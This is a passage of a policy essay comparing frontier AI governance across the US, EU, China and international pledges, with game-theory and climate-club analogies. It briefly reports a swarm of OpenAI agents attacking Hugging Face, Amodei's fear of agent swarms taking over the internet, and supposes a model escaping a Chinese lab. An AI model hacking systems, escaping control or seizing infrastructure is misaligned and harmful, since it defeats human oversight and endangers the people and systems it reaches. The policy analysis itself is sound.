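US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, then drafted the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about dangerous AI. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) concluded that the wording could cancel all three state laws on frontier developers.

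In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four colleagues. It would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, but leave states free to regulate how people use AI. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would have to undergo a yearly audit and publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements. The largest would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

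The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. Disobeying an order could bring fines of up to $10 million a day. No American law now gives an official this specific power. Restraint would move from "not done" to "partly done" on the scale for the six jobs, because an enforceable rule would cover most of the leading developers.

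This is how nesting should work. The federal government would take over a job states do badly, since no state can judge a classified threat or halt a project in another state. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive the reports and enforce the rules. The override in the 2025 budget bill would have blocked state rules without adding federal ones.

But Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. The House sent the bill to committee on 23 July, the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and it lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks Democratic control could bring a federal standard.

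### The White House Accord

Without a federal law, the Trump administration has relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers submit models for government testing for up to 30 days. Domino Theory objects that the public cannot see the testing method, that the administration has cut staff at the agencies involved, and that the tests cover only closed models, which leaves out China's open ones.

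On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", better known as the White House Accord. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company promises internal controls on dangerous capabilities, an internal team to check that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator to check them again, and an independent board committee to oversee everyone. The controls should also stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

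The Accord's auditor goes beyond California's law, which does not require one. But the auditor checks only whether the company's controls operate as the company intends. The Accord sets no compute threshold, names no regulator and has no penalty. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

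The companies have since agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026 each should have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards and aim to have held a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

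### Europe's law and China's

The EU AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, according to the certification company Nemko Digital. The European Commission lists loss of control among those risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

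The code of practice gives providers a detailed way to comply with the act, wherever they are based. Companies that refuse to sign it must still obey the act and show in some other way that they do. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code was too restrictive, and TechInformed found no Chinese company on the list when the code started.

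The Commission can evaluate models and fine providers. It can also order providers to take corrective measures, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The AI Office may lack the staff to use these powers well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising models by 2030, whereas enforcement started with 36.

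Even so, the EU is the best working example of nesting in AI governance. National authorities supervise most uses of AI, while a single EU office examines the most capable models, which few of the 27 member states could do alone. A provider that thinks the Commission has overstepped can go to the EU's Court of Justice. But this arrangement depends on treaties in which the member states accepted common laws and a common court, so it is weak evidence that levels will fit together without a binding agreement.

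China also has a patchwork of rules. Domino Theory describes rules on recommendation algorithms from 2021, deepfakes from 2022 and generative AI from 2023, which several agencies administer. Developers must submit models to the Cyberspace Administration for security tests before offering them to the public, a compulsory check that the United States lacks. But the tests focus on content, including whether answers fit official values. The 2023 rules do not apply to systems that a company develops without offering them to the public in China, and a loss of control could begin with such systems.

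Chinese officials could presumably stop a domestic project even without a specific law. Foreign governments cannot count on them to do so, though, because no rule specifies when China would step in.

### The Paris Declaration

The Paris Declaration has the most practical content of any arrangement above the EU level. Nine governments and nine companies signed the same text. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Some of these companies are far from the frontier, such as Black Forest Labs, which is known for image generators, and Synthesia, which makes video avatars.

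The Declaration makes three commitments, and their wording varies considerably in strength. The signatories "are committed to" a common framework for evaluating models, which would also cover loss of control, and they agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They look to the network of AI safety institutes for help with the methods, but six of the network's ten members, including the United States and the EU itself, did not sign the Declaration.

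In the second commitment, on responsibility, the signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that the competent national authorities have set or recognised. The promise therefore depends on national rules. A French company must comply with European standards, but for OpenAI and Anthropic the national authority is the American government, which has set no binding standard for frontier models. The companies also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, so a company that already decides who sees its models can continue to do so.

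Governments "recognize the need" for laws that make clear who pays for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. Developers "acknowledge" that people can strip the safeguards from models with downloadable weights, but neither statement obliges anyone to act.

The third commitment covers early warning. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, one of the firmer commitments in the text. The signatories also see value in a shared classification of incidents and faster exchange of information, including about "precursor signals" of serious harm. But they agree only to explore whether a body to handle this would help. The text published on Government.nl gives no date for any of these tasks.

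The missing names matter as much as the wording. Google and Meta stayed out, as did the American and Chinese governments. Both companies had signed the White House Accord, though, so companies have sorted themselves into overlapping groups:

| Company | EU code of practice | White House Accord | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
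| xAI | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No |

Governments have also signed some agreements and not others. Germany and Australia signed the September Call for Control of Frontier AI Models but not the Declaration, while Britain, France and Japan signed the Declaration but not the Call. Overlapping membership can be useful, since Anthropic and OpenAI carry commitments from one group to another. But a company can also choose the group whose demands suit it, and nobody is responsible for tracking which developers belong to none.

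### One practice, level by level

Safety frameworks have moved up through more levels of governance than any other practice. They began with Anthropic's policy of September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised governments that they would publish frameworks defining intolerable risks and would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the intolerable level.

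The practice then entered regulation. Under the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, signatories write a framework, give it to the AI Office, and publish a summary only where this helps to manage the risks. That September, California required large developers to publish their frameworks and let its attorney general seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois followed. The FRONTIER Act would add minimum requirements and a yearly audit.

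This is the best case for polycentric governance in AI so far. In about two years, and without a treaty, a company's voluntary document became a promise to governments, then part of a regulator's code, and then a legal duty. Each level added something the previous one could not, such as a regulator to read the document or a fine for ignoring it.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls the American part of this process "reverse federalism", in which states develop common rules and Congress then adopts them. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome, because it wants Congress to override the state laws afterwards and replace three regulators with one. It also wants the federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to evaluate the most capable models before release but not to approve or block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could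 release the model without penalty. This would give the federal government much less power than the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would.

Companies also spread rules between jurisdictions by following the strictest market's rule everywhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. This happens when one worldwide version is cheaper than several. Safety frameworks meet that condition, since a document written for Californian law costs almost nothing to publish in Japan. Products are easier to vary by market. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its multimodal models from the EU, citing uncertainty about European rules, and released them elsewhere.

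No Chinese law requires such a framework, although Zhipu's promise in Seoul shows that Chinese companies can make such commitments. At every level so far, each company still decides for itself which risks are tolerable. The EU can question that decision, and the FRONTIER Act might narrow the choice through its minimum requirements, but nobody has set a single threshold for all developers.

### Where the levels collide

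The rules disagree about which developers are dangerous enough to cover. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of California's, and each government combines compute with money in its own way. The FRONTIER Act would require a framework from developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, whereas California looks only at whether yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. Three invented companies show what follows:

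| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Yearly revenue | $600 million | $100 million | $100 billion |
| AI spending over three years | $700 million | $2 billion | $50 billion |
| Presumed systemic risk in the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must publish a framework in California | Yes | No | No |
| Must publish one under the FRONTIER Act | No | Yes | No |

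A federal override would therefore remove a duty from company A and impose a new one on company B. Whether the public ended up better informed would depend on how many companies resemble each one. DeepSeek's R1 falls below all of these thresholds, though the EU can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk.

Incident reporting rules also overlap. A signatory of the EU's code has five days to report the theft of its model's weights. California allows 15 days for a critical incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, but it counts a theft only if it causes death or injury. New York allows 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act would cover a theft even if nobody was hurt. A company with a serious breach might have to file several reports on different timetables while its security team is busy responding.

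Lawmakers could fix most of these problems. SB 53 lets state officials accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, so a federal rule could work alongside the state law. SB 53 also stops Californian cities from passing their own rules on the same risks, just as Congress may stop states from passing theirs. Common forms and a single deadline would help too, and the Paris signatories' plan to align the classification of incidents is a step towards them.

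Conflicts between countries' rules are harder to resolve. American courts settle disputes between a state and the federal government, and the EU's court settles disputes between a member state and the EU, but no court settles conflicts between American and European rules on frontier AI. The World Trade Organization could in principle hear a complaint that an AI rule is a trade barrier, but it could not decide which threshold is safe, and its appeals body has not functioned since 2019.

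Governments have even signed texts with opposing aims. On 2 September 2026 all the G20's members, including the United States and China, endorsed the Carolina Principles, which discourage AI-specific legislation and reserve new law for problems that existing rules do not address. The EU and France endorsed them a month after the EU started enforcing the largest AI-specific law in the world. Two months later France, Britain, Canada and Japan signed the Paris Declaration, which affirms the "absolute necessity" of rigorous evaluation standards. A government can argue that frontier AI is the sort of problem for which the principles allow new law, and because neither text is binding, nobody has to decide whether that is right.

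### What has no home

The largest gap is the lack of a body that could set one threshold for American and Chinese developers. The Paris signatories cannot do it, because neither government belongs to the group. The institutes' network does not include China and has no power over anyone. The G20 includes both countries, but at their September meeting its members endorsed light regulation and *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), a text about industry and growth. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February, 86 countries, including the United States and China, called for secure and trustworthy AI. *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (Daily Sabah, 2026) reports that their declaration contained no concrete commitments.

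The United Nations comes closest in membership. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, and Brookings (2026) reports that the Secretary-General called there for a global governance system. The American government rejects that idea in principle. In New Delhi, the head of its delegation advocated "the rejection of global governance" in favour of national AI sovereignty (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

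Supporters of polycentric governance could fairly reply that a common threshold doesn't have to come from a common body. China could copy California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, much as New York did, and imitation has already produced much of the agreement between existing rules. But rivals that share a threshold only by imitation would find it hard to keep it up to date. If algorithms keep improving at the pace Epoch AI estimated, in two years a training run of about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations will match a run of 10²⁶ today, yet fall well below the threshold. Whichever country lowered its threshold first would burden its own developers, with no assurance that the other would follow.

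The FRONTIER Act would make this worse in one respect. According to its summary, officials could raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary does not mention lowering them, so Congress might have to pass a new law each time better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous.

The rules do not cover governments' own projects either. EU rules exempt military AI, the White House Accord binds only companies, and the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful federal activity. If the United States or China built its most dangerous system inside a defence ministry, none of the arrangements in the inventory would require it to tell anyone. People harmed by a foreign model would also struggle to get compensation, a problem the Paris signatories have noticed but not solved.

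### The level that climate policy has

At the global level, the Paris Agreement requires very little but gives climate policy a shared goal, which AI policy lacks. Companies can compare their climate targets with its limits of 1.5°C or 2°C, but they have no agreed level of risk to compare their AI safety frameworks with.

AI governance has rough counterparts to the Paris Agreement's registry, accounting rules and calendar. The repository that the Paris Declaration's signatories plan could become a public register, the institutes' joint tests could develop into common accounting rules, and the UN dialogue meets again in 2027. The UN has also set up a scientific panel on AI, loosely comparable to the body that advises climate negotiators. These could support a similarly light top level, in which each government would keep its own rules but have to publish them and strengthen them on a schedule.

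Existing AI rules do not oblige governments to take part. In climate policy, nearly every state accepted that duty, and lower-level rules could build on it. In AI, the heaviest duties fall on companies and come from whichever governments have chosen to impose them. More state laws or company codes would not put the Chinese government under any obligation to the American one.

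## Whether promises are kept and returned

No rule obliges the American and Chinese governments, or the companies they host, to hold back for each other's sake. Polycentric governance therefore depends on each choosing to hold back because it expects the others to do so. Elinor Ostrom thought this could happen through reciprocity. In her account, people who deal with each other repeatedly learn who keeps promises, and a good reputation attracts willing partners. Reciprocity can also undermine cooperation, since people who feel cheated usually stop contributing.

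### What talking achieves

Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested part of this in *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992). Groups of eight divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared pool whose returns fell as the group put more into it. When the players had 25 tokens each and could not talk, they earned 21% of the pool's maximum yield. One discussion raised this to 55%, and a discussion before every round raised it to 73%, although nobody could enforce what the group agreed. Groups that talked once and chose their own system of fines reached 90% after paying for the fines. When the experimenters imposed fines and allowed no discussion, the figure was 9%.

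Temptation mattered too. With only 10 tokens each, and so less to gain from cheating, groups that talked before every round reached 99%.

Like other laboratory games, these are a weak guide to how governments behave, because the players represented only themselves and saw the group's total after each round. A government's reputation can also change with an election. The United States has joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice, so other countries have to consider what the next president will do as well as what the current one promises.

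Simple game theory shows how slow detection weakens reciprocity. Suppose that two developers each gain 3 a month while both hold back and 1 a month while both race. One that secretly races while the other holds back gains 5 until the other finds out, after which both race for good. Let δ be the chance, each month, that the contest goes on for another month, and k the number of months it takes to discover cheating. Holding back is then worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, and cheating is worth (5 − 4δᵏ)/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if

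3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, which means δᵏ ≥ ½.

δᵏ is the chance that the contest is still going when the cheating is detected. With these invented payoffs, a promise holds only if that chance is at least 50%. This requires δ to be at least 50% if detection takes one month and at least 89% if it takes six. A developer that expects the next few months to decide the contest would cheat even if it were certain to be caught later, because it would not expect a later round in which it could be punished.

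### Pledges that followed pledges

Governments have sometimes responded to each other's climate pledges with their own. In November 2014 the United States and China announced their targets together, which helped prepare the way for the Paris Agreement a year later. In September 2020 China promised to become carbon neutral before 2060, and within about five weeks Japan and South Korea announced net-zero targets for 2050. It is hard to know how much China's announcement influenced the other two, since both had their own reasons and faced pressure from elsewhere.

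Announcing a distant target is easy, though, and few countries strengthened their 2030 targets in the latest round. Barrett and Dannenberg, who used chip games to test cooperation against a common danger, also published a version modelled on pledge and review in 2016. Letting players review each other's pledges led groups to set higher targets and pledge more, but had little effect on what they contributed.

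### What AI companies did after promising

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test models before release, share information about risks and protect model weights. Nine more companies joined later. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

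The scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would get a zero. A rival deciding whether to reciprocate faces the same limitation, because it also sees only what the company discloses.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific, and signatories had until the next summit, in February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. Of the 16 original signatories and the few companies that joined later, 12 eventually published one, some of them late. Zhipu AI, the only Chinese company in the original group, was not among them. Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management, with scores from 8% to 35%. A low score indicates a weak plan but doesn't mean the company broke its promise, because the Seoul text left companies a lot of freedom over the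 content.

Companies also agreed in Seoul to be open about how they were applying their frameworks, and several then released models before publishing anything about their safety:

| Model | Release | First safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None; OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
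| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |

Google called the March release experimental, and OpenAI first offered Deep Research only to its highest-paying subscribers. Each company decided for itself whether this excused its late report. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but the company suffered no obvious harm. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, so similar delays can now lead to fines.

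The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies, is broader. In its winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu (by then called Z.ai) received a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI far more capable than people. The institute campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, which may make its standards severe, but its ranking is broadly similar to the other scorings.

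Two companies have also made their own restraint depend on what rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anthropic originally promised to pause training if its models outran its safeguards, but it dropped that unilateral promise in February 2026, partly because competitors were pressing ahead. Both companies were open about the incentives, but this kind of reciprocity can lower standards, because the least careful serious competitor can now weaken the safeguards of the others.

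### Testing a rival's models

OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated in the summer of 2025 by each running its own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help simulated users with dangerous requests, such as making drugs or biological weapons, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered far more and made more mistakes. The companies published both sets of results in August.

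Anthropic and OpenAI each let the other publish unflattering findings about it, and each also reported some findings in which the other did better. Ostrom would have expected trust to grow from this kind of exchange. But the models were already on the market, and the testers used the kind of access customers buy, with some safeguards relaxed. Neither company saw how the other trained its models or what it had not yet released. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking its terms of service, so the two could cooperate on tests even while in conflict over products.

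### Calls to slow down

By 2026 the companies were discussing a slowdown, a much greater sacrifice than testing. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In July, employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,386 signatories. They described "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

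Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September. As Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explained, two things had changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

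1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. They check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that outside evaluators had started work at the company. He also proposed legislation with "speed limits" on self-improving AI but still rejected a complete halt.

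Amodei's case for going first rests on what he calls a "race to the top". He writes that when job candidates tell a rival they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, the rival almost always becomes more interested in that practice. This may well be true, but he is describing his own company's influence, and the practices that spread this way are probably the easiest to copy.

In late November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on how well successive OpenAI models predict text, and suggested using this measure to set limits for the whole industry. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can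 get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke the rules. OpenAI also said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost".

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's equivalent figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that this measure would make a poor limit on its own.

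This exchange is the best example of reciprocity between AI companies so far. OpenAI disclosed something that could help its competitors, and a competitor did the same about two weeks later, though no law required either disclosure. However, the companies exchanged only information, and neither has yet given up a model because the other did.

### The trouble with the measure

The measure is perplexity, which rises when a model gives the correct next piece of text a lower probability, so lower is better. A model that gives each correct next piece a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Developers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

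A model's perplexity score depends on how it splits text into pieces, called tokens. Suppose one model treats a long word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/8, for a perplexity of 8. Another splits the word into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. The whole word still has a probability of 1/8 (½ × ½ × ½), but the perplexity is 2. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple per-token limit would make them look much closer to the limit. Companies could fix this by scoring every model per character on the same hidden text, but they would have to trust whoever held the text.

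Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good answers after it has learned to predict text. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general measure of ability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan objects that a cap on loss would push developers towards more of this training, which has safety problems of its own.

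Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a cap could slow progress. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, ability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as the ability of the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. It may not hold, because companies would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't restrict.

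Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, conclude that such a limit would help, though less than other ways of slowing down. They also warn that developers could game it. For example, a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and would presumably score badly on ordinary text. The measure would therefore be useful within a wider set of rules, but companies that did not trust each other could not rely on it alone.

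### What each company would have to believe

Before agreeing to a limit, a company would have to believe that the limit was not designed to hurt it. Anthropic currently has the strongest public model, so a slowdown that kept everybody in place would favour Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this objection to Amodei's plan and asks why the industry should police itself at all, though Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed the plan. OpenAI's measure, if used carelessly, would stop Anthropic first. Even if neither company intended this, its rival's lawyers could still worry about it.

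A company would also have to believe that the others were complying, and that it would find out soon if they were not. Outside evaluators working inside each laboratory could help. If they all came from the same organisation, it could confirm to every company that the others were within the limit, without passing on trade secrets. Anthropic has proposed that outside evaluators track how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. But evaluators in one company's laboratory cannot check another's, so the scheme would need evaluators whom everybody trusted in every laboratory near the frontier.

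Finally, a developer would have to believe that nobody outside the agreement would catch up. In the worked example of ten developers, half of them could undo the other half's restraint by speeding up modestly. Amodei wants the democratic companies to act together without giving up "the United States' lead in AI", and supports continued limits on chip exports to China. Those conditions would make it easier to win support for the agreement in Washington. But a Chinese developer has good reason to see such a plan as a way to keep it behind, and so has little reason to slow down in return.

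Trust between the people involved would help, as it did in the laboratory groups. The leaders of the main companies are few and know each other well, but some have parted on bad terms. Amodei left OpenAI to found a competitor, and Musk, who helped found OpenAI, later sued it.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Even companies that trusted each other might break US law by agreeing to a pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but usually condemn an agreement to limit output without considering any justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement not to develop and sell products.

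Courts might not accept safety as a defence either. When an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings, the US Supreme Court called the argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act.

Felstead compares several ways for companies to pause. A company that pauses on its own, under public pressure, faces little legal risk but achieves little because the others carry on. If each company signed a separate contract with the same auditor, who tested models and triggered pauses, the arrangement would be easier to defend legally. A formal agreement between the companies would be the riskiest, because the features that would let rivals trust a pause, such as firm commitments, notification and penalties for leaving, are also the evidence that a prosecutor would need to prove an illegal agreement.

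The risk is real. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit on 21 September, about a week after Amodei's essay, alleging that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown, possibly harming paying subscribers. The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", accusing the companies of seeking protection from smaller competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

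These critics have a point, because a legal exemption would benefit the three or four leading companies even if they never slowed down. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. Existing law probably allows shared tests and incident reports, which do not limit any company's output, but a joint pause is harder to fit within it.

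Felstead prefers a law that would require developers to stop when they cross a defined threshold, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Relying on a law removes much of the appeal of a purely voluntary pause, because the companies would need the government's help to make a credible promise to each other. An American law would still leave out Chinese developers.

### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments agreed in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. Economic officials from both sides met in New York in September and discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. When Xi Jinping visited Washington a few days later, the two governments formally established the dialogue, set its next round for November and agreed to create a channel for communicating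 about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match almost word for word, though the American one says "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI".

Optimists can point out that rivals have begun this way before. In June 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a treaty that ended their nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The hotline did not cause the treaty, which they had been negotiating for years, so the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is a better example. American and Soviet naval officers met regularly to review dangerous encounters between their ships. They kept meeting through most of the hostile 1980s, and their navies had fewer serious incidents. Officials who discuss accidents every year learn which of their counterparts tell the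 truth, as Ostrom would have predicted.

One argument that the US-China arrangement is only a communication channel is that neither government's text defines an incident, requires anyone to report one or provides for checking reports. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the summit as short on breakthroughs and contrasts Xi's remark that AI must develop under human control with Trump's repeated dismissal of fears about AI.

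Beijing and Washington also have a poor record of using their existing lines. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. AI incidents would also be harder to check than near-collisions at sea, where both navies were present and each could compare the other's account with its own. If an AI model escapes from a Chinese laboratory and people there recapture it, American officials may never learn of the escape. A government that reported one would reveal how capable the model was and how badly the laboratory had guarded it.

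The channel could still improve incident response, but it does nothing for restraint. Governments would need far more trust to agree to hold back than to agree to call each other. Routine messages would be little evidence that such trust was growing. It would be better evidence if one government used the channel to report an embarrassing failure that the other could not have discovered, and the other helped contain the damage before trying to take advantage of it.

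## Whether outsiders can be made to comply

A channel for reporting accidents does not restrain a developer that refuses to cooperate. The communities Ostrom studied dealt with rule-breakers through penalties that started small. A farmer who took water out of turn might pay a token fine the first time, a larger one later, and eventually lose access to the canal. This worked because the community controlled the canal and the offender had to go on living there.

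Governments have no such power over each other. Canada missed its Kyoto target and left the protocol without paying anything. So states that want to punish an outsider have to withhold something from another part of the relationship, such as access to their markets. A group of states that does this, or that gives its members a benefit outsiders can't get, is called a club.

### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

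*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) starts with the carbon price a country would set if it acted alone. If a tonne of CO2 does $25 of damage worldwide and one country suffers a tenth of it, that country has reason to charge its own polluters only $2.50 a tonne. Given the actual sizes of countries, these self-interested prices average about 12% of the price that would be best for the world.

Joining forces helps less than one might expect. Imagine ten identical countries. Each unit of emissions cuts, wherever it happens, is worth 2 to every country, and a country that cuts x units pays x². On its own, a country cuts one unit. In a coalition of m countries, members count the benefit to all of them, so each cuts m units. The numbers are invented, but the costs rise in the way Nordhaus assumes:

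| Members of the coalition | Net gain of each member | Net gain of one that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 19 |
| 3 | 23 | 23 |
| 4 | 28 | 31 |
| 10 | 100 | 163 |

Each of the ten countries gains only 19 by acting alone and would gain far more if all ten cooperated. But a member of a coalition of four does better by leaving, because its costs fall from 16 to 1 and it still gets most of the benefit of the others' efforts. Nordhaus finds that voluntary coalitions of identical countries hold together at only two or three members, however many countries there are. To keep all ten in, the others would have to impose a penalty of more than 63 on any country that left.

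### The climate club

A coalition could punish a deserter by polluting more itself, but that would hurt every member too. Nordhaus proposes a trade penalty instead. Members of the club would charge their polluters at least an agreed carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. In the model, a small tariff slightly benefits the country that levies it, so members have no reason to waive it.

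Nordhaus calculates what the United States would gain or lose by joining at a carbon price of $25, when the other rich countries have already joined. Without a tariff, it would gain $7.0 billion a year by staying out and lose $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4% tariff, it would lose $8.6 billion by staying out and gain $35.5 billion by joining, so joining is worth $44.1 billion a year more than staying out.

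Nordhaus then tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model of 15 regions. Without a tariff, no region joined at any price, and a club that started with the Kyoto Protocol's original members fell apart. With tariffs, the result depended on how much the club asked of its members:

| Carbon price per tonne | Emissions cut if every region joins | What tariffs of up to 10% achieve |
|---|---|---|
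| $12.50 | 9% | About 2–3% brings in every region |
| $25 | 18% | About 2–3% brings in every region |
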